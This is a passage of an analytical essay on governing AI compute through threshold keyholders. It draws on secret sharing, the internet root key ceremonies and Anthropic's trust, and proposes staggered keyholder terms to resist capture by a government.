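Unlike a judge, who loses the vote on leaving a court, a keyholder who leaves still has their share, which is a number they may have copied. Proactive secret sharing deals with this by replacing all the shares from time to time without changing the secret. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed the method in 1995, in *Proactive secret sharing*, for secrets that have to last many years. A thief might collect *k* shares one at a time over such a period, but has to start again after each renewal.

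Suppose that Chloe's term ends and Dev takes her place.

1. Ana and Ben choose random numbers, say 1 and 3, and tell each other but not Chloe. The total, 4, is an addition to the old step.
2. Ana is one step from the secret, so she adds 4 to her share and gets 14, or 3. Ben is two steps away, so he adds 8 and gets 10. The secret is still 7.
3. Dev's share has to be twice Ben's minus Ana's, which is 17, or 6. To avoid showing Dev their shares, Ana and Ben agree on another random number, say 5. Ana sends Dev 5 − 3 = 2, and Ben sends 20 − 5 = 15, or 4. Dev adds the two messages and gets 6.
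4. Ana and Ben erase their old shares and the random numbers.

| Holder | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 |
| Chloe | 5 | None |
| Dev | None | 6 |

Any two of the new shares still give 7. If Chloe combines her old 5 with Ana's new 3, she gets 2 and learns nothing. Later schemes can pass a secret to an entirely new committee, even one with a different size and threshold. Each outgoing holder splits their own share among the incoming holders, who each combine the pieces they receive.

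All this depends on people erasing their old shares, as Amir Herzberg's mailing-list summary (1995) makes clear. If *k* shares from the same period survive, the people who have them can still use the key, even after their terms end. Chloe's copy is harmless only if Ana and Ben have both deleted theirs. In general, at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the old holders must delete their shares, and nobody can prove to others that no copy exists. Keeping shares inside sealed devices that cannot export them reduces the problem, but then everyone has to trust the devices.

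The holders also need private channels and a way to detect cheating, since Ben could send Dev a wrong number and leave him with a useless share. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) presents a scheme in which trustees can check that their shares are valid. The scheme withstands an attacker who controls every trustee at some point, but only a limited number in any one period.

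An electoral majority is harder to defend against because it keeps the seats it fills. Refreshing the shares makes a departing keyholder's share useless, but it does not protect against a new keyholder who is loyal to the government. The time a government needs to get *k* loyal keyholders still depends on when seats open.

The mathematics doesn't protect anyone's term either. Ana and Ben could have used the same four steps to replace Chloe on her first day, without her consent. Any *k* holders can replace the rest this way, so protection against removal has to come from the law or from devices that accept only properly appointed successors.

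### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain name system, a public system that turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, has divided control of an important key since 2010. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to this single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA service.

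The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that have no network connection and can destroy it if they detect interference. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a representative who attends the ceremonies explains that outsiders witness them to maintain public trust. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the other attendees as ICANN staff, external auditors, and staff from Verisign, the company that prepares the keys for signing. Each ceremony normally covers the signing needed for one upcoming quarter.

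IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 seats for these outsiders. Seven cryptographic officers serve a site on the US east coast and seven serve one on the west coast. Three of a site's seven officers are enough to activate its devices. The other seven representatives hold shares of what is needed to recover the key from a backup, and five of them must take part to recover it. Twelve more people stand by as replacements.

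Volunteers send a statement of interest, and ICANN chooses among them as seats open. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign may serve. Officers are replaced at the ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) lists the replacement of two western officers on the agenda for the ceremony held in California on 12 February 2025.

IANA mentions no fixed term for the 21 seats. According to its list of start and end years, the 19 people who have given up a seat served about ten and a half years on average. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, left after three years, and three others stayed for fifteen. Four of the original group from 2010 still serve.

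Without a schedule, the departures bunched together. Five replacements arrived between 2010 and 2021, but fourteen arrived between 2022 and 2025, including all seven of the eastern officers. Three of those seven joined in 2022 alone, as many as the site needs to activate its devices. There's no sign that anyone exploited this, and three officers could do little without the staff who control the building. Still, an appointer with bad intentions would have had to wait twelve years for enough openings at that site, but could then have filled three within a year.

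The ceremonies show that volunteers from many countries can keep a shared key working for sixteen years. They are weaker evidence of how keyholders behave under political pressure, because root keyholders oversee a routine signature that everyone expects. AI keyholders would have to rule on contested requests from governments and companies, perhaps at short notice.

### What the proposals for AI chips contain

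*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses letting several parties share control of the "start switch" for risky training runs through digital votes and vetoes. Within one country, the votes could go to regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares this to nuclear weapon locks that need several authorised people to open them. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, because everyone with a veto over new technology would gain enormous power. Voters would also need to know what a run was for, and companies may not want to tell them. Some cryptographic proofs can establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, but this works only for certain claims.

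*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, presents a more developed design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as requiring several states to approve any large training run. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

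Chips of this kind could also be made to stop working unless they received regular updates, for example every three months. If *k* of *n* keyholders had to sign each update, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them could shut down every chip by refusing. With a threshold of 5 out of 7, three people could do this. A quarrel that left seats empty, like Slovakia's in 2019, would have the same effect. Without the deadline, the chips would continue to run under the last set of rules, much as a holdover keeps an official in place after their term expires. Petrie and colleagues would let the interval change with circumstances.

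*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what is technically feasible, describes two other versions, in which a training run needs signatures from all the parties. A government would then have to capture every seat to approve a run on its own, but one hostile member or vacant seat could block any run.

Requiring approval for training runs would also miss part of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, because plotters with access to a finished model only need to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the votes to some uses of finished models, and Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting models so that only approved chips can run them.

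Researchers disagree on which jobs are large enough to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four give figures, and these would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference. Three of the four would also require licences or monitoring for smaller runs, starting at 10²² or 10²⁵ operations. A low limit would give keyholders far more requests to judge. Somebody could try to avoid the limits by linking many small groups of chips. To prevent this, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests chips that communicate quickly only within a fixed group.

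| Component | State of development in 2026 | Length of keyholders' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold signatures and share refreshing | Available | Left to the users |
| Internet root key ceremonies | In operation since 2010 | No fixed term |
| Chips that can prove what software they run | On sale for cloud security; not yet safe against a state that has the chip in its hands | Does not apply |
| Sealed enclosures with a second processor | Designed; Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out ways to build or retrofit them | Not specified |
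| Shared approval of training runs | Proposed | Not specified |

The sealed enclosure is the hardest part, and a government that can open one without triggering its tamper response doesn't need the keyholders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that high physical security "could take several years". It says the gap between today's commercial protection and what governance would need is substantial but narrowing.

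None of these proposals sets a term for keyholders, staggers their appointments or provides for one who resigns. The three-month update limits how long a set of rules lasts, but the same people could keep signing updates indefinitely.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has an outside body with term rules, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the trust holds no keys to any cluster. Anthropic created it to choose a growing share of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five members with one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first members, and the trustees elect their successors but must consult the company about them. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic.

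Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that terms are short so that trustees frequently face re-evaluation by their peers. Long judicial terms rest on the opposite reasoning. If a simple majority decides, three trustees could decline to re-elect the other two within a year. However, a new government gains nothing from the short terms because it appoints none of the trustees.

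In practice, trustees have served for anywhere from months to years. Neil Buddy Shah, one of the first five, is still the chair. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, also founding members, had left by January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Anthropic announced that Cuéllar gave up the seat that August to become a senior executive at the company. Critics of judicial term limits worry about this kind of move. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of the five seats was still empty in October.

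Vacancies have also left the trust without a majority on the board, at least for a time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May. In early October, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

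Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the trust's directors are to form a majority of the board. The company's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups once most of the founders have left and their special voting rights have ended. As at Airgas, this would slow a hostile investor, but the trustees, who choose most of the directors, would still have one-year terms unless the company and the trust changed the length.

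## A rotation schedule for AI compute keyholders

Nobody has yet run a computing cluster with rotating keyholders, so the schedule below is a design calculation. It applies the experience of courts, central banks and election commissions to hardware that engineers have not built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and lists among its open questions who should choose the keyholders and what should happen when one does not respond. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions that an early prototype of chips that enforce rules was demonstrated successfully in November 2024, but says they are not ready for use.

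### Misuse and obstruction

Suppose *n* keyholders serve evenly spaced terms of *T* years, and *k* of them must sign before the chips will start a large job. A government with *k* loyal keyholders can approve anything it likes. A government with *n* − *k* + 1 can stop everything, because fewer than *k* willing signers remain. The formula for courts gives a guaranteed delay for each:

- (*k* − 1)*T*/*n* years before a government can misuse the system
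- (*n* − *k*)*T*/*n* years before it can obstruct the system

The delays before misuse and before obstruction add up to (*n* − 1)*T*/*n* years, whatever the threshold. Requiring one more key adds *T*/*n* years to the delay before misuse and takes the same amount off the delay before obstruction. Only longer terms add much to both.

Obstruction by a keyholder can be as dangerous as misuse. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a keyholding state that can secretly bypass the locks on its own chips. It could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign updates.

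A high threshold also makes accidents more damaging. The International Association for Cryptologic Research required all three of its election trustees to use their keys before anyone could read the votes. In 2025 one trustee lost a key, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

With an odd number of keyholders and a simple majority as the threshold, *k* is (*n* + 1)/2, and both delays equal *T*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*). For both to last *L* years, terms must be

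*T* = 2*Ln*/(*n* − 1) years.

As on a nine-seat court, nine keyholders therefore need nine-year terms to outlast a four-year majority and eighteen-year terms to outlast an eight-year one.

| | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal keyholders needed for misuse | 5 | 7 |
| Loyal keyholders needed for obstruction | 5 | 3 |
| Delay before misuse, nine-year terms | 4 years | 6 years |
| Delay before obstruction, nine-year terms | 4 years | 2 years |
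| Delay before misuse, eighteen-year terms | 8 years | 12 years |
| Delay before obstruction, eighteen-year terms | 8 years | 4 years |

Requiring seven of the nine keyholders to approve a decision suits a country that fears a reckless government more than a compute cluster it can't use. But even if keyholders serve eighteen-year terms, a government in power for only four years could gain a veto just as its term ended.

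Requiring more signatures for some decisions than for others softens this trade-off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that changing the rules on the chips should need every signature, while a majority could extend the current rules when they are about to expire. A body of nine could require seven signatures to change the rules and five to renew them or approve a training run. Three hostile keyholders could then block changes to the rules, but it would take five to stop the chips. Blocking changes is also dangerous, since lax rules might stay in force after a new risk appears.

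### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that a government starts with no allies and that no keyholder leaves early. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using eighteen-year terms and the fastest case, in which a seat opens on the government's first day. For early departures, it gives the median wait, assuming that keyholders leave independently and that the government fills each vacancy with an ally.

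| Situation | 5 of 9: misuse or obstruction | 7 of 9: misuse | 7 of 9: obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allies, no early departures | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Two inherited allies whose terms end late | 4 years | 8 years | 0 years |
| 5% of keyholders leave early each year | 6 years | 9.5 years | 2 years |
| 10% of keyholders leave early each year | 4 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| One midnight appointment by the previous government | 10 years | 14 years | 6 years |

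Allies appointed during a party's earlier time in office weaken the schedule most, and most governments will have some. Suppose nine keyholders serve eighteen-year terms, with seats opening in the first and third years of each four-year term of government. Two parties alternate in office every four or eight years, and each fills every vacancy with a loyalist. A returning party then finds four of its earlier appointees still in place. The next seat to open is held by an opponent's appointee, so filling it gives the party five of the nine keyholders. The schedule therefore delays a majority by eight years for a new party but by only a few months for an established one.

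With a threshold of seven, the returning party could not act alone, because it would stay at five keyholders until it left office again. But each party would always have at least three keyholders, so either could block the other.

Early departures are also likely. Judging by IANA's list of root keyholders, between 5 and 6% have left each year since 2010. About 15% of US Federal Reserve governors leave each year. One reason, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, is that many are professors who would lose their university posts after two or three years away. AI experts may have even stronger reasons to leave.

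If 5% of keyholders leave early each year, a government that starts with no allies among them has a 12% chance of gaining five out of nine within four years. If 10% leave early, the chance is 45%. The eight-year guarantee fails 87% of the time at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, because in the last two years a single early departure is enough to break it. Nine-year terms are weaker still, with a 64% chance at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one that a government gains its fifth keyholder within four years.

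These problems can also occur together. If a government starts with two allies in a body that loses 10% of its members a year, it would typically have a majority after two years.

A midnight appointment delays the next government by two years, but it also helps the party that makes it. A government that fills four seats in eight years could fill a fifth just before leaving office. Its party would then have a majority of the keyholders for ten years, possibly while other parties governed, and could block every training run the new government wanted.

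### Rules that protect the schedule

The simplest rule against midnight appointments is to set a date before which nobody may fill a seat. Whoever holds the power to appoint on that date makes the choice, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held in 2015. The term should also start on that date, even if the appointment comes later, as in the Philippines and, according to the Congressional Research Service, at the Federal Reserve.

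The rotation date should fall well away from any change of government. The American Constitution Society (2014) recommends making US Supreme Court appointments in odd years, when no presidential election is near. A Senate that refused to confirm anyone in early 2023, for example, would have had to justify the empty seat until the November 2024 election.

Some politicians might still block appointments so that their own party can fill the seats later. The Cato Institute describes a scenario in which a Republican Senate blocks a Democratic president's Supreme Court nominees in 2025 and 2027, and the Republican who wins in 2028 then fills four seats instead of two. On a body of nine keyholders, two empty seats would cut the next government's wait for a majority from eight years to four. The opportunity would come up often. In simulations in *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, 62 to 75% of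 vacancies, depending on the plan, arose while the president's opponents controlled the Senate.

Automatic seating removes the incentive to delay an appointment. If an official withholds an oath, as Poland's president has done, the person chosen should take the seat after a set period, say sixty days. Refusing to confirm a candidate is different, because a confirming body should have that power. *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* suggests that if the senate rejects a candidate, the seat should go to a backup whom the president named when making an earlier appointment. The senate could still reject candidates but could not hold the seat open for the next president.

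A successor can't sign without a share of the key, and *k* existing keyholders must cooperate to create that share. If the threshold is five, a hostile group of five could block any successor it disliked. As a further safeguard, the devices that store the shares would have to carry out the replacement automatically on the due date.

Another protection against early departures is to give each seat two ranked alternates, named at the same time as the keyholder. If either alternate drops out, the current appointer adds a name at the bottom of the list, so a new government cannot place its choices ahead of its predecessors'. It gains a seat early only if the keyholder and both original alternates leave. At a departure rate of 10%, this cuts the new government's chance of gaining a majority within four years from 45% to 0.2%.

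Over eight years, alternates help less. The chance of an early majority is still 18% if 5% of people leave each year, and 64% if 10% do. These figures assume people leave for unrelated reasons, but a government that could drive out a keyholder could probably drive out the alternates too.

Internet keyholders already have substitutes. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, each substitute must meet the same requirements as an active keyholder and be ready to step in immediately. IANA chooses among them when a vacancy arises. This is reasonable for a technical task, but a political body should fix the order of replacement in advance.

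A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing keyholder's term, as in the Philippines. If four keyholders resigned together and their successors got full terms, those terms would all end together. The schedule would then guarantee a delay of only two years, instead of eight, against a government that took office just before they ended.

Keyholders should also leave when their terms end, whether or not a successor is ready. IANA does the opposite and expects officers to continue until it has inducted a replacement. It can make officers retire after five years, but it replaces no more than one such officer per regular ceremony. This keeps experience in the group, and nobody gains much by delaying a replacement. In a political body, an appointer could keep a favourite in place by not naming a successor.

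Without holdovers, the risk is that seats will be left empty. If all appointments stopped, a body with a threshold of five would become unable to act after eight years at the earliest, and one with a threshold of seven after four. Terms that end strictly on time therefore require automatic seating.

None of these rules helps against a party that returns to office and finds four old allies still among the keyholders. The only good remedy is to give most of the appointments to bodies the government doesn't control. If a government can choose only three of the nine keyholders, it can never appoint a majority of five, however long it stays in power. The body that filled a seat should also fill any vacancy in it, including an early one.

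The appointing bodies must also be hard for one party to win at the same time, unlike the three that PiS held when it filled Poland's monetary council in 2016. A court whose judges serve long staggered terms would be a better appointing body than a second elected chamber. Foreign governments are another possibility, since no domestic election can change them.

Aarne and Petrie expect each key to belong to a major state or bloc. A new government would then control its state's key from its first day. They mention that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but think states would pressure those representatives to vote together. Rotating terms could reduce that pressure if a state split its key among nine people and the chips counted its approval only when five of them had signed.

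### The schedule, year by year

In this example, a new government takes office every four years, in January of years 1, 5, 9 and so on. Nine keyholders serve eighteen-year terms, and one seat opens on 1 July of every odd year. Parliament chooses three keyholders by simple majority, so in practice the government chooses them. The country's senior judges choose another three, and a group of partner countries chooses the last three.

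| Year | Seat filled | Chosen by | Length of the term just ended | New term ends in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine | Three by each body | No earlier term | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 |
| 3 | 1 | Parliament | 2 years | 21 |
| 5 | 2 | Judges | 4 years | 23 |
| 7 | 3 | Partner countries | 6 years | 25 |
| 9 | 4 | Parliament | 8 years | 27 |
| 11 | 5 | Judges | 10 years | 29 |
| 13 | 6 | Partner countries | 12 years | 31 |
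| 15 | 7 | Parliament | 14 years | 33 |
| 17 | 8 | Judges | 16 years | 35 |
| 19 | 9 | Partner countries | 18 years | 37 |
| 21 | 1 | Parliament | 18 years | 39 |

No seats open in even years, and the three bodies only fill gaps in the lists of alternates. From year 17 on, every keyholder serves an eighteen-year term or the remainder of one.

If one government chose all nine of the first keyholders and then lost the next election, its appointees would still be a majority until July of year 13, more than eight years after it left office. Dividing the first appointments among three bodies prevents this. Each body should choose its three people before a lottery assigns their terms, so that it cannot save the longest term for its favourite.

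Keyholders in the first group who serve very short terms should be allowed a full term later, but only after a gap. Without the gap, they would have a reason to please whoever makes the next appointment to their seat.

Approving a large training run or renewing the current rules takes five signatures, and changing the rules takes seven. The three keyholders from any one appointing body cannot approve or stop a run on their own, but they can block a rule change. Keyholders from two bodies acting together can approve a run but need one more signature to change the rules.

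A government that stays in office for eight years makes one or two appointments after the first group. Suppose it also gains control of the judges' choices on its first day. If it starts without allies among the keyholders, it gets its fifth after twelve years at the earliest, because the partner countries fill every third seat. If it starts with two allies among the partner countries' keyholders, and their terms end late, it could have five after six years. If it somehow controls all three bodies, the guaranteed delay is eight years again.

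This arrangement depends on the partner countries more than on the length of the terms. Many people would object to foreigners having a say over domestic computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts similar resistance to any system that lets outsiders switch off a country's chips. A national academy of sciences or a self-renewing trust could choose those keyholders instead, but the government may be able to influence both.

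### Can a government go around the keyholders?

A government could send soldiers to seize the data centre instead of waiting for vacancies, and then try to open the chips. The sealed enclosures might make the hardware useless to it, but a state with enough time and expertise might defeat them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware is impossible to break. Inspectors from the partner countries could then at least raise the alarm.

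Seizing the chips openly is riskier for a government than quietly filling seats, because soldiers, courts and other countries have a chance to react. The schedule can force a would-be dictator to act in public, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

A government might also use chips without locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that suitable locks would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to spread widely. Until then, most computing power would have no locks. The paper also reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Training larger models this way would weaken any system that controls only big clusters. Locks on new chips therefore need to be combined with a register of old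 chips and limits on linking those chips together.

A government may find it easier to change the law than to break the hardware. A parliament could abolish the keyholders, or a president could dismiss them. In the United States, courts would probably treat approval of training runs as executive power, and since June 2026 presidents have been able to dismiss at will most officials who exercise that power. A constitutional rule would help against an ordinary majority, but not against one large enough to amend the constitution, like Tisza's in Hungary.

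The chips offer some protection here, because even if the law were repealed, they would keep enforcing the old rules until seven keyholders signed new ones. A government could order unlocked replacements, but these would take years to design, manufacture and install.

That protection creates a democratic problem, since voters should be able to end an arrangement they no longer want. One answer is to let parliament repeal the system by ordinary vote, but have the repeal take effect only after the next general election. The devices could accept the repeal automatically if a second vote confirmed it. A government would then have to win another election before it could remove the locks, but a lasting majority could still remove them.

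Threats against keyholders are harder to deal with, because they can work on the first day. Under the schedule above, six of the nine keyholders might live in the country. A government that arrested or blackmailed five of them could approve any run. Changing the rules would still require seven signatures, at least one of them from abroad.

To prevent forced approval, at least *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders must be out of the government's reach. With nine keyholders, that is five people if the threshold is five, and three if it is seven. The country could therefore require seven signatures for the largest runs, though any three keyholders could then veto them. Wide dispersion is possible, since IANA's 21 active keyholders come from 17 countries, with no more than three from any one country. But their task is far less contentious, and a country might not accept foreigners in most of the seats.

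Keyholders could also have a distress signal, such as a second code that looks like a signature but locks the system for a week. This would help only until the government learned who had used it.

### Who answers for the keyholders?

Nine unelected people would have great power over an important industry for up to eighteen years each. Courts have the same weakness, but they hear arguments in public and publish their reasons. Keyholders should have to do the same, with a delay for genuine commercial or security secrets. The system should record each keyholder's vote, even if the chips receive only a shared signature that doesn't reveal individual votes. Publishing the votes exposes keyholders to pressure, so publication might come a year after the decision.

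A narrow task would also limit the harm keyholders can do. They should decide whether a request meets published conditions, and a court should hear appeals and remove keyholders for stated causes such as bribery. Aarne and Petrie suggest a permanent minimum that would let small computing jobs always run, and that no keyholder could take away. They compare it to a bill of rights, but warn that early versions of the hardware may not support it.

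Keyholders near the end of their terms may think about their next employer. *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* estimates how often this could matter on a court with eighteen-year terms. In 42% of years, the court would be split five to four and someone in the majority would have less than two years left. AI companies can offer large salaries, and Anthropic has already hired one of its own trustees. The pensions and employment limits proposed for judges would also help with keyholders, though they might put off good candidates.

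Eighteen years is a long time in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued for a full term, computing power would grow about seventy-billion-fold. A limit that covered only the largest training runs when a keyholder took office would cover trivial ones long before the term ended. The keyholder's technical knowledge would go out of date just as quickly.

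Regular updates can keep the limits current, and technical staff on short contracts can supply the technical knowledge. Keyholders mainly need the judgement and independence to refuse an improper request, which should last longer than technical knowledge. Even so, few people would serve a full eighteen-year term. If 10% leave each year, only 15% would complete it, compared with 39% for a nine-year term.

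Shorter terms are reasonable if three separate bodies make the appointments. With nine-year terms, one seat would open every year, and a government that controlled only parliament's choices could never have more than three keyholders. If it also controlled the judges' choices from its first day, it would need at least six years to gain a fifth keyholder. If it controlled all three bodies, it would need four years. A country confident that its appointing bodies would stay independent could accept these delays to get keyholders who know the field and finish their terms, but a country where one party often controls all three bodies would need eighteen-year terms.
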